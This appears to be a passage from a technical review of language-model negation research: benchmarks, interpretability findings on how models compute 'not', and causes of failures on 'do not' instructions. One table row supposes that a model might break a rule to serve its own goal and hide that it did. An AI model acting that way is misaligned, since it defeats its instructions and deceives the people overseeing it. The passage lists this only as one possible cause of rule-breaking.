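Better tests are designed so that a model can't reliably infer the answer from the presence of a negation word. In one item that Truong and colleagues used, "They watched me constantly for weeks" implies "They did not leave me on my own for weeks", so the correct label is "entailment" despite the "not". Another benchmark, CondaQA, asks the same question about several versions of a passage. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes one version that paraphrases the original, one that changes the scope of the negation and one that removes the negation.

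*Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) is a benchmark of 1,261 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, in which a model has to choose the correct negation from up to four options. The example below is simpler than most of the real items.

| Option | "The man who owns the car is my neighbour" |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | The man who owns the car is not my neighbour |
| Local negation | The man who does not own the car is my neighbour |
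| Contradiction | The man who owns the car lives in another country |
| Paraphrase | The car's owner lives next door to me |

The table below shows scores for models given no solved examples, five or ten.

| Model | None | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.7% | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.2% | 47.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.3% | 68.7% | 70.4% |

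Random guessing would score about 25%, but a model that only looked for "not" could usually rule out the contradiction and the paraphrase and score about 50%, which makes these results less impressive. With no examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 26% of the items wrong, and in 77% of those it chose the local negation, which negates the wrong part of the sentence.

Models can learn much of this from a little training. When So and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,772 sentences paired with their negations, its error rate, scored by the probability it gave each option, fell from 56% to 20%.

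Some of the errors count as errors only under a strict definition of negation. The logical negation of "P and Q" is "not P or not Q", so Thunder-NUBench treats "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" as a wrong answer for "He submitted the report and attended the meeting". This answer is a local negation, meaning that it negates only one part of the sentence. It makes the original false, but it is a contrary rather than the contradictory, because both sentences are false if he did not submit the report. The standard prompt, "Negate the sentence", doesn't specify which of the two is wanted. Before fine-tuning, the base Llama model chose the local negation for 64% of such compound sentences, compared with 26% of sentences with a relative clause ("who owns the car").

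So and colleagues didn't test any reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The three commercial models they tested are small and now old. *Thunder-KoNUBench* (Jung, So and colleagues), a related Korean benchmark, tested 47 models and also found that negation lowers performance.

### Reasoning models and the meaning of "not" in rules

In a set of rules, "not" can have several precise meanings. Suppose Alice is on call if Bob is not, and Bob is on call if Alice is not. Whether Alice is on call depends on how the rules treat missing information.

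| Reading of the rules | Is Alice on call? |
|---|---|
| Accept whatever holds in at least one consistent outcome (credulous) | Yes |
| Accept only what holds in every consistent outcome (skeptical) | No |
| Allow a third value for circular cases (well-founded) | Undefined |
| Treat failure to prove a claim as its negation (negation as failure) | The proof never ends |

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, generated 120 sets of rules, used logic software to find the correct answer under each reading, and asked models to follow a stated reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. The older reasoning model o4-mini averaged 94.8%, and most of its errors were on the third reading, where it recognised that a loop was undefined but treated the result as false. The three open models did much worse. DeepSeek-R1 32B, also a reasoning model,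 scored between 31% and 72% depending on the reading, and Qwen2.5-coder 32B scored between 59% and 74%. All three changed their answers on more than half of the rule sets when the researchers changed only the order of the rules.

The perfect scores show that the best models can apply an explicit definition of "not" through a long chain of rules. But the rules have a simple, regular form, so the scope of "not" is never ambiguous. Skill with explicit rules also doesn't guarantee good answers to short questions. When Yoon and colleagues negated questions in their tests, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time.

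*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested whether models grading Korean customer-support conversations changed their verdicts when the same criterion was worded affirmatively or negatively. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning on, never changed its verdict when the criteria were in English, but did so in 3.5% of cases when they were in Korean. Models that handle negation well in English may therefore be less consistent in other languages.

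### When the answer key is the problem

Many negation tests accept only "Yes" or "No", so a model's preference for one answer can look like skill or failure. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might", with reasoning turned off where possible. Qwen3-0.6B answered "Yes" to nearly everything and still scored 55% overall. The researchers therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and those whose correct answer is "No", and report the lower of the two as the model's "floor". A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the highest floor was 0.675.

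Accuracy depended heavily on how the negation was worded. It averaged 52.3% on questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but only 33.6% on questions using "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. Hasan and colleagues point out that people often use "Is it not correct that ...?" to invite agreement. On that reading, "Yes" means the statement is correct, but under the answer key it means the statement is incorrect.

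Opus's 21% accuracy on a two-way question is far below chance, so the model must have been following some consistent pattern. Reversing the answer key to match the everyday reading raises its score to 79%, almost the same as its 78% on the "incorrect" and "invalid" versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corresponding scores are 83% and 79%. These two models probably interpreted the question as many English speakers would. This explanation fits Gemma 4 31B less well, since it scored 92% on the prefix versions but would score only 63% with the key reversed.

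For some questions, neither of the two options is correct. For example, one premise is "Savir might be at the party", and the negated question asks whether it is false that Savir will probably be there. The answer key lists "Yes", because "might" doesn't imply "probably". But "might" doesn't rule out "probably" either, so the premise doesn't settle the question. Opus 4.7 scored 25% on negated questions about invalid inferences, its lowest score in any category, which may be partly due to the answer key. Adding a third option, "can't tell", would separate models that misread the negation from those that correctly treat the question as open.

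## How a transformer computes "not Y"

Researchers have two main hypotheses about how a model gets from "not an amphibian" to "dog", a process that benchmark scores can't show. Under suppression, the model promotes words for animals and then demotes those for amphibians. Under construction, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable answers, such as mammals. In 2026, two research groups traced the computation inside open models. One found mostly construction, while the other found suppression combined with a stock alternative. The groups also explain wrong answers differently.

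### Two routes to the same answer

The invented logits below show how each route could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

| Contribution | "frog" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" promotes animals (both routes) | 5 | 5 |
| Suppression lowers amphibians | −4 | 0 |
| Construction raises other animals | 0 | 4 |

"Dog" leads by 4 logits either way, so we have to look at the intermediate steps to tell which route the model used. Suppression needs a component whose output lowers the logits of "frog", "toad" and "newt", while construction needs one whose output raises the logits of words such as "mammal" and depends on the combination of "not" and "amphibian".

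Models have attention heads that could support either suppression or construction. Zhou and colleagues note that earlier studies found heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to. Such heads could suppress Y. The antonym heads that Elhelo and Geva found could construct "not Y", at least when it has a one-word name.

### A shift in the right direction, but too small

Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts by putting 162 questions into four templates, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". The affirmative prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not". Each pair has two one-word answers, y₊ for the affirmative prompt ("frog") and y₋ for the negated one ("dog"). They tested six base models of roughly 7 billion parameters each. Base models are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

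The sensitivity measure starts from the lead of one answer over another after a prompt P:

Δ(P; a, b) = logit of a − logit of b

sensitivity = share of pairs in which Δ(P₋; y₋, y₊) > Δ(P₊; y₋, y₊)

Suppose a model gives "frog" a score of 9 and "dog" a score of 5 after the affirmative prompt P₊, then 8 and 7 after the negated prompt P₋. The score for "dog" minus the score for "frog" rises from 5 − 9 = −4 to 7 − 8 = −1, so the pair of prompts counts towards sensitivity. But "dog" still scores lower than "frog" after P₋, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong.

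| Base model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

These models clearly respond to the negation, but the sensitivity score doesn't show how strongly, because a shift of 0.01 logits counts as much as a shift of 4. Some of the shift may come from "indeed", which could raise "frog" in the affirmative prompt. The choice of answer words matters less. When the researchers averaged over several answers per prompt, accuracy on negated prompts was 53% to 64%, still far below the affirmative scores.

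Copies of OLMo 2 saved during training suggest that the models with accuracy near 50% were not guessing between the two words. OLMo 2's accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, whereas a guessing model would have stayed near 50%. This pattern resembles the U-shaped curves on older benchmarks and probably has the same cause.

### Following "not" through Llama

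Zhou and colleagues traced the computation in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and in Mistral 7B. They began with the activations at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian". At each layer, they reduced these activations to two dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to separate affirmative prompts from negated ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts, so attention had already carried information about the earlier "not" or "indeed" to "amphibian". The test doesn't show that the model has combined the meanings of the two words. It also doesn't isolate "not", since a classifier could do just as well by detecting "indeed".

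The result then has to reach the final token, where the model makes its prediction. To find the layers that move it there, the researchers used an ablation they call attention sinking. It lets the final token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, a start marker with no meaning. Heads with nothing useful to move tend to attend to that marker anyway. Across the six models, those two tokens already received 64% to 80% of the final token's attention, so the ablation should disturb a model fairly little. In Llama, sinking the attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Swapping in the attention outputs from the affirmative prompt pointed to the same middle layers.

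To see what those layers pass on, the researchers applied the logit lens to their attention outputs at the final token. For "not a gas" the outputs promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". To check this at scale, the researchers took the ten most promoted words at each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out any that related to "not Y". It found at least one for more than 80% of the prompts. It also found words related to Y among those whose scores the outputs lowered most, for more than 30% of the prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers conclude from this that the model uses both routes and relies more on construction.

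The 80% figure comes from a lenient test. Each prompt had 90 promoted words, and one match was enough. The grader's instructions also included an example that accepted "remaining" and "commercial" as evidence of "not biodegradable". Some matches must be coincidences, and the paper doesn't report how often the same grader finds "not Y" words in the outputs for affirmative prompts. The peak at layer 14 is better evidence, because the ablation independently showed that the layers around it matter.

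MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 then turn this intermediate meaning into an answer. The researchers calculated how much more each MLP favoured y₋ over y₊ on the negated prompt than on the affirmative one, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for the features responsible. On a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The researchers inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found features like this in only 8. In the others, either the features were not interpretable or the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for the effect.

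### Late attention that favours the excluded answer

If the middle layers handle "not an amphibian" correctly, something later must make "frog" more likely again. Zhou and colleagues tested this by sinking attention in every layer from a chosen one to the end. With the best starting layer, which was always past the middle of the model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45–58% to 64–69%. In Llama, it rose from 50.5% to 67.8% with sinking from layer 17 onward. Accuracy on affirmative prompts changed little.

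The heads responsible are called shortcut heads because they promote words that often occur with "amphibian", whether or not "not" comes before it. These heads help with ordinary sentences, where those words are usually right.

The shortcuts explain only part of the failure. Without late attention, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, compared with half for random guessing. The gain is probably also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer where the ablation starts by its score on the same prompts. The ablation removes all late attention at once, so it can't show which heads cause the errors.

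### When models repeat "Madrid"

Yoon and colleagues had models write out their answers instead of comparing the scores of two words. They took questions about facts, fictional worlds and images from six existing datasets and negated each one with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which gave 105,048 pairs. When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether its answer changed under negation, and whether a changed answer was still the right kind of thing, such as a city for a question about capitals.

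| Model | Answer changed | Changed answer was the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than the largest Gemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Neither of the commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, is its maker's strongest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* documentation, Luna roughly corresponds to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 models.

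Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though the strength of this pattern varied between models. One might expect the opposite, since a model that is confident that the answer is Madrid should be able to name somewhere else easily.

Models also repeated the original answer more often when it was their most frequent reply to that type of negated question. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what isn't a country's capital will do well on Spain and badly on France. The pattern held in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset. It may be partly circular, because an answer that a model often repeats is more likely to be its most frequent reply.

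### Could the models have taken "not" for a slip?

Hardly anyone asks "What is not the capital of Spain?" on purpose. A person who saw the question might assume that "not" was a typo for "now", or that the writer had left something out, and answer "Madrid". A model could likewise read "not" correctly and still answer "Madrid", because it assumed the user meant to ask a different question.

The quality checks on the dataset don't rule this out. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to filter the questions for grammar and for whether the target and scope of the negation were clear, and told it not to reject a question merely for being unusual in conversation. Three of the authors applied the same criteria to a sample. The criteria didn't include whether a reader would believe that the negation was intentional.

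How the researchers put the questions to the models therefore matters a great deal, and the paper gives few details. It describes no instruction to take the negation literally. For the open models it specifies greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. It doesn't state whether any of the models could reason before answering. The commercial ones could have if they were left at their default settings. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Sonnet 5 uses adaptive thinking unless a developer turns it off, and OpenAI's *Model guidance* gives medium as the default reasoning effort for GPT-5.6 models. We therefore can't tell from the 48% and 60% how well these models handle negation with reasoning on, or with it off.

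Other evidence suggests that slips aren't the whole explanation. One of the six datasets uses unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where repeating the original answer makes a plainly false statement. Yet all eight models changed their answers less often on this dataset than on the main set of factual questions (51% versus 66% for Claude Sonnet 5). Zhou and colleagues' prompts are also natural, and base models still got about half of them wrong.

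The objection still stands for the commercial models because no one has tested it on them. An easy test would be to ask for "a city that is not the capital of Spain", which nobody would take for a typing error, and count how often they still answer "Madrid".

### Weaker retrieval and a stock alternative

To see how models get these questions right, Yoon and colleagues studied cases where a model gave a suitable alternative, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. One path at a time, they replaced what attention carries with its value from the other version of the prompt. They then measured what percentage of the change in preference between the two answers this undid.

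The effect of "not" travelled indirectly, much as in Llama. It first reached words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11 (15%), and then moved from those words to the final token in layers 22 to 25 (22%). The direct path from "not" to the final token accounted for only 1.3%.

The researchers subtracted the final-token activation for each original prompt from that for its negated version. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean at layer 22. They call this mean difference the negation signal. When they subtracted it from negated prompts at layer 24, Gemma gave its original answer in 41.8% of cases, up from 4.6%. Since the same vector works for capitals, occupations and colours, it can't specify the alternative answer. Like the antonym function vector, it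 must trigger later computation that depends on the rest of the prompt.

The results are weaker in other model families. A similar subtraction raised the share from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it had no effect at layer 24 but some effect at earlier layers.

Later in Gemma 3 12B's computation, the heads that look up the original answer attend less to "Spain", the word they need for the lookup. In one layer 31 head, attention to such words fell from 36% to 9%. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer in the right category by supporting cities in general. Certain MLP neurons then favour particular cities, which tend to be the same whichever capital the question excludes.

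The researchers confirmed that these parts contribute to the change in preference by restoring them to their values from the original prompt. Restoring five heads undid 21% of the change, restoring 256 neurons undid 25%, and restoring both undid 35%, so most of the change remained. Restoring equal numbers of randomly chosen components undid about 2% at most.

The neurons also suppress more than their description suggests. Doubling their response to negation lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.3 and that of the alternative by 1.1, so the alternative rose relative to the original answer only because the original answer fell more.

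When a model repeats its original answer, the same changes occur but are weaker. In the layer 31 head, attention to words like "Spain" fell only from 38% to 17%. Strengthening both the heads' and the neurons' changes stopped the repetition in 42% of 606 such cases.

This diagnosis does not explain why models repeat the original answer more often when they are more confident in it, and the cause is unknown. If models repeat confident answers because they retrieve them more strongly, the lookup heads should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. The researchers did not find this in any of four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the heads supported the original answer less in failures.

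### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the shift that a negation already causes until the original answer loses, then trains the model to produce the exaggerated result. The target logits for the first token of the answer are

target = z₊ + β(z₋ − z₊), with β ≥ 1

where z₊ holds the untrained model's logits after the original question and z₋ its logits after the negated one. With β = 1 the target is what the model already does. Larger values stretch the change. ALiT uses the smallest β at which some other word beats the original answer by at least αm. Here m is the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the original question, so a more confident answer requires a larger correction. The researchers set α to 1 and allowed β to reach at most 20.

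Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 after the original question, so m is 4. After the negated question, "Madrid" scores 8 and "Paris" 7. The negation has moved "Madrid" by −2 and "Paris" by +1, but "Madrid" still wins. For "Paris" to lead by 4, we need

(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4

which gives β = 8/3. The target scores are then about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 7 and the shifts were the same, "Paris" would already win by 2 where a lead of 1 is enough, so β would stay at 1.

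The training loss has two parts:

loss = KL(model's probabilities after the negated question ‖ target probabilities) + 4 × drift on original questions

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second part penalises changes to the model's answers when there is no negation. ALiT doesn't require a list of acceptable alternatives, but it can only amplify a useful shift that the model already makes. If the negation doesn't change the logits, the target is the model's existing output.

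The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one dataset of factual questions, PopQA, and compared ALiT with three established methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give a sample alternative answer, unlikelihood training penalises the original answer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches the model to prefer an alternative over the original.

| Training | Changed, PopQA | Changed, five other datasets | Right kind, other datasets | Variety, other datasets |
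|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Variety is the share of replies that differ from the most common reply to that type of question. Unlikelihood training and DPO removed the original answer but often replaced it with the wrong kind of thing. Supervised fine-tuning made the model fall back on a few stock answers. ALiT largely avoided both problems, and the model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0 to 77.7.

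ALiT's rates of change were 40% when the original answer was also the model's favourite reply and 67% when it wasn't. No weighted average of those two figures can produce the 85% or 97% in the table, so this split must use different cases or weights, and the paper doesn't explain which. The lower rate for favourites suggests that they remain a problem after training.

Gemma may have been treating questions like "What is not the capital of India?" as mistakes. Training on thousands of such questions teaches a model to take them literally, so ALiT could raise Gemma's score without improving its grasp of negation. The five other datasets wouldn't expose this because they contain the same odd constructions. The researchers didn't test ALiT on ordinary instructions not to do something.

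### Why the two accounts differ

Much of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Many of the phrases that Zhou and colleagues negated leave answers with something in common, so a model can construct a meaning for the negated phrase. For example, matter that isn't a gas is mostly solid or liquid, and a place that isn't near the ocean is inland. But the cities that are not the capital of Spain share nothing except that they are cities. A model can construct little more than "some other city" from that, so a stock alternative is a reasonable answer.

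Some of the evidence for construction could reflect stock alternatives. When a model promotes "America" after "not in Asia", it may have worked out a meaning for the phrase, or it may default to "America" whenever a question rules out a continent. Telling these apart requires varying the excluded continent and checking whether the promoted word changes to suit. Yoon and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that the words the neurons promoted most changed little. Zhou and colleagues didn't report such a comparison.

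The methods also differ in what they can detect. In Gemma, much of the suppression consists of a head adding less support for "Madrid" under negation than it does on the original prompt. The head doesn't lower "Madrid" on the negated prompt, so the reduction appears only when the two prompts are compared. Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to negated prompts alone, so they would have missed this kind of suppression, and their 30% is probably an underestimate.

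Differences between models probably matter less. One group studied base models and the other instruction-trained models, but both examined a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version depended most on attention around layer 14. In the instruction-trained version, removing the negation signal had its largest effect at layer 13. Instruction training therefore seems not to have moved the computation much.

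The two explanations of failure overlap. Zhou and colleagues attribute failure to late heads that promote the excluded answer. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to a correction that is too weak, and one sign of this weakness is a head about two-thirds of the way through Gemma that still attends to "Spain" and supports "Madrid", much as a shortcut head would. But heads can't be the whole cause. In the 606 failures, removing what five such heads took from words like "Spain" reduced repetition only from 100% to 95%, while doubling the neurons' changes reduced it to 59%.

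A smaller study of an older model also points to the middle layers. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, built 12,000 sentence pairs for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They scored the model's response to negation with

score = log P(t after the affirmative text) − log P(t after the negated text)

where t is a target word. By patching activations, they found that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 had the most influence on this score.

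The paper's conclusions about GPT-2's competence are less secure, because it counts every positive score as a failure. On sentences about capitals, every pair scored above zero, with an average of 2.04, which means that negation made the target roughly 8 times less likely. A model that handles "not" correctly should do this if the target is the true answer, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it is. Removing the influential heads raised the score on the study's own sentences but slightly lowered it on a separate benchmark, from 0.762 to 0.755. The heads affect how GPT-2 responds to negation, but the study doesn't establish whether they help or hinder.

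### How people process "not"

The two groups also interpret research on how people process negation differently. Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they say first bring the original meaning to mind and then use it to decide what to exclude. Zhou and colleagues cite brain research as support for construction. Psychologists disagree about how people process negation, so neither interpretation is secure.

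The two-step model in psychology holds that people understand a negation by first considering the affirmative meaning and then rejecting it. *"Looking at" Negation* traces the idea to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who described understanding "this is not blue" in this way. The rival fusion model holds that people can go straight to the actual state of affairs, at least when there is only one alternative. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* explains that a reader of "The door is not open" can directly imagine a closed door, but "The dress was not red" doesn't specify another colour, so the reader starts by imagining a red dress.

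*Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) fits suppression better, although Zhou and colleagues cite it, among other papers, as support for construction. In one experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" and moved a mouse to rate their meaning on a scale from "bad" to "good". About half a second after the adjective appeared, the cursor drifted towards the adjective's side of the scale (here, "good"). From 0.7 seconds it moved towards the opposite side but stopped short of where people placed "bad". In a separate experiment that recorded brain activity, a classifier could still identify the adjective after "not", but less accurately than in affirmative phrases. The researchers conclude that negation weakens the representation of "good" rather than replacing it with "bad".

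Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, offer a simpler partial explanation of that brain result. Readers see the same word, "good", in both conditions, so we should expect some similarity in their brain activity. The difference that "not" makes still needs explaining, and they caution that nobody has shown that this difference gives "not good" its meaning.

Other experiments conflict with the two-step model. In *Looks at what isn't there*, people heard negated sentences in Croatian, their first language, or in English, their second, while a camera tracked their eyes. They never looked more at the location linked to the denied situation than at the one linked to the true situation. Studies also disagree on whether "not" makes the denied thing harder to bring to mind. *Activation levels of plausible alternatives in conversational negation* describes one study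 that found this effect and another that didn't.

The contrast between models and people is therefore provisional. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that later research questions a strict sequence of steps, and they did not test people on their questions. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same prompts, some with one obvious alternative (a door that is not open) and some with many (a dress that is not red). If models build a new meaning for "not open" but only weaken the meaning of "red" for "not red", the two groups may each have described half of the same process.

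## "Do not" instructions and why they fail

Following a prohibition such as "Do not mention the price" requires more of a model than answering a negated question. The model has to apply the rule to every word it writes, sometimes over a long conversation, and often while the rest of the task makes the forbidden output likely. When a model breaks the rule, the cause may have little to do with how it processes "not".

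### Four ways to break the same rule

Suppose a sales assistant running on a language model is instructed not to tell customers the price, but does so anyway. At least four different causes could produce the same reply.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | The rule has no effect on the output | Deleting the rule leaves the chance of mentioning the price unchanged |
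| Outweighed | The rule makes the price less likely, but not by enough | The chance falls but stays high, and violations are most common where the model would nearly always have given the price |
| Forgotten | The rule works at first and loses its effect as the conversation grows | The same request gets a compliant answer early on but not later, and restating the rule helps |
| Another aim | The model takes the rule into account and acts against it | The model can state the rule, breaks it mainly when that serves some goal, and may hide what it did |

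No single test shows why a model broke a rule. Improvement after a reminder suggests forgetting only if the model obeyed the rule earlier, because a reminder could also strengthen a rule that was outweighed from the start. A model that can repeat a rule when asked may still not have used it when writing its answer.

### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

The most detailed study of a model using a word it was told to avoid is *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), which tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is" or "Spill the", has one obvious single-word answer. The prompts include idioms, facts, common-sense statements, creative sentences and surreal ones. Rana accepted a prompt only if a language model that hadn't seen the intended answer also produced it.

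Each prompt asks for exactly one English word. A second version of each prompt adds a rule such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the rule, for a total of 40,000.

Rana's main variable is semantic pressure, the probability P₀ that the answer starts with the forbidden word when there is no rule:

P₀ = sum over spellings v of P(v | prompt) × P(the word ends there | prompt, v)

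The spellings differ in capitalisation and whether they start with a space. The second factor counts "Paris" but not "Parisian". Violations rose steadily with pressure.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend:

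chance of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −2.95 + 2.76 P₀

For a word with a prior probability of 0.1, z is −2.67 and the chance of a violation is about 6%. For a prior of 0.9, z is −0.47 and the chance is about 39%. The rule cuts the likely word's probability by more than half but still fails more than a third of the time. Individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so it predicts average rates much better than the result for any one prompt.

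The one-word answer format makes compliance unusually hard. A model told to name the capital of France without saying "Paris" could write "the city on the Seine" if it were allowed a longer answer, but with only one word it must either answer wrongly or break the rule.

### How much the rule suppresses the word

Rana also measured how much the rule lowered the forbidden word's probability, from P₀ to P₁. A prompt counts as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the rule contains the forbidden word. Of the 2,500 prompts, 624 failed. Among prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or more, the rule lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. Among prompts with a pressure below 0.2, it lowered the probability by an average of 0.02 in successes and raised it by an average of 0.41 in failures.

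Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, as Rana acknowledges. If a word starts at 0.95 and remains above 0.5 under the rule, it can't have fallen by more than 0.45. The rise at low pressure also mostly follows from the definition, although Rana argues otherwise, because a word that starts at 0.1 usually has to gain probability to become the most likely answer. The definition doesn't guarantee that such cases exist, but they made up 62 of the 1,004 low-pressure prompts.

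In 33% of the failures, the word's probability fell by 0.1 or less. The model may still have registered the rule in these cases, because a small change in a probability near 1 can be a large change in logits. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95, for example, is a shift of about 1.7 logits against the word. In another 40% of the failures, the probability fell by more than 0.1, so the model clearly registered the rule, but something outweighed it.

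### The last six layers

Rana applied the logit lens at each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27) and found almost no probability on the forbidden word until layer 22. Without the rule, the word's probability then rose together in high-pressure failures and successes, to 0.94 and 0.93. With the rule, it still reached 0.86 in the failures, but in the successes it peaked around layer 25 and ended at 0.22. These figures track only the word's first token, which other words can share. That probably explains why the drop in successes is smaller than 0.90.

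At layer 27, the MLP pushed towards the forbidden word in both groups, by 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention pushed against it, by 0.8 logits in failures and 1.2 in successes, so the groups differed more in the MLP. The strongest support for the forbidden word comes near the end of the computation, as with the late-layer shortcuts in question answering.

To test causes, Rana replaced the residual stream at the answer position in 250 prompts with the stream from the run without the rule, one layer at a time. Replacing it after layer 27 reproduces the output without the rule, so the 0.38 rise in the word's probability that Rana reports there for successes is the rule's total effect and doesn't help locate the mechanism. Replacing it after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07, so the last two layers must have reapplied most of the suppression, using information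 about the rule from earlier positions.

In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which means the rule had raised it on average. But Rana balanced this sample across pressure levels, so low-pressure prompts made up about a fifth of the sampled failures, compared with a tenth of all failures. The average therefore exaggerates how often a rule backfires.

### Does naming a word make it more likely?

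In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent, an effect now known as ironic rebound. *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) was an early paper arguing that large AI models, mainly image generators, show the same effect.

Two effects could produce this result in a language model, and only the second would be a problem with negation. First, naming a bear might make "bear" more likely whatever the sentence says about it, since models often reuse words from their prompts. Second, the prohibition itself might backfire, so that "Do not mention the bear" makes the word more likely than a prompt that names the bear without forbidding it does.

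In Rana's data, adding the rule raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. Counting increases of any size, this happened in about 410 of 2,500 prompts, and the model complied in well over half of those. Rana did not test prompts that named the word without forbidding it, so these figures can't separate the effect of naming the word from the effect of forbidding it.

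Attention patterns didn't separate failures from successes. The model attended more to the forbidden word, "Paris", than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper gave no rates for successes, and without them the pattern in failures can easily look like an explanation.

The strongest claim of rebound comes from Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models a topic and a "do not mention" rule, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler text. They then measured

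rebound = log₂ p(forbidden word) − average log₂ p(forbidden word) after the longest fillers

A positive value means that the word is more likely soon after the rule than long after it. But both terms come from prompts containing the rule, and a recently mentioned word could be more likely even after "Do mention the bear". The other comparison removes the whole rule, including the word, so neither comparison isolates the effect of "do not". Most of the models were small or old, and one of the largest, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little rebound or the opposite effect.

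Ramnauth and Scassellati included the missing condition in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026). They had Llama 3.1 8B write descriptions for 136 prompts covering 17 concepts, and counted how often the model named the concept.

| Added to "Describe an arctic environment" | Descriptions that named the concept |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Include white bear | 48.3% |
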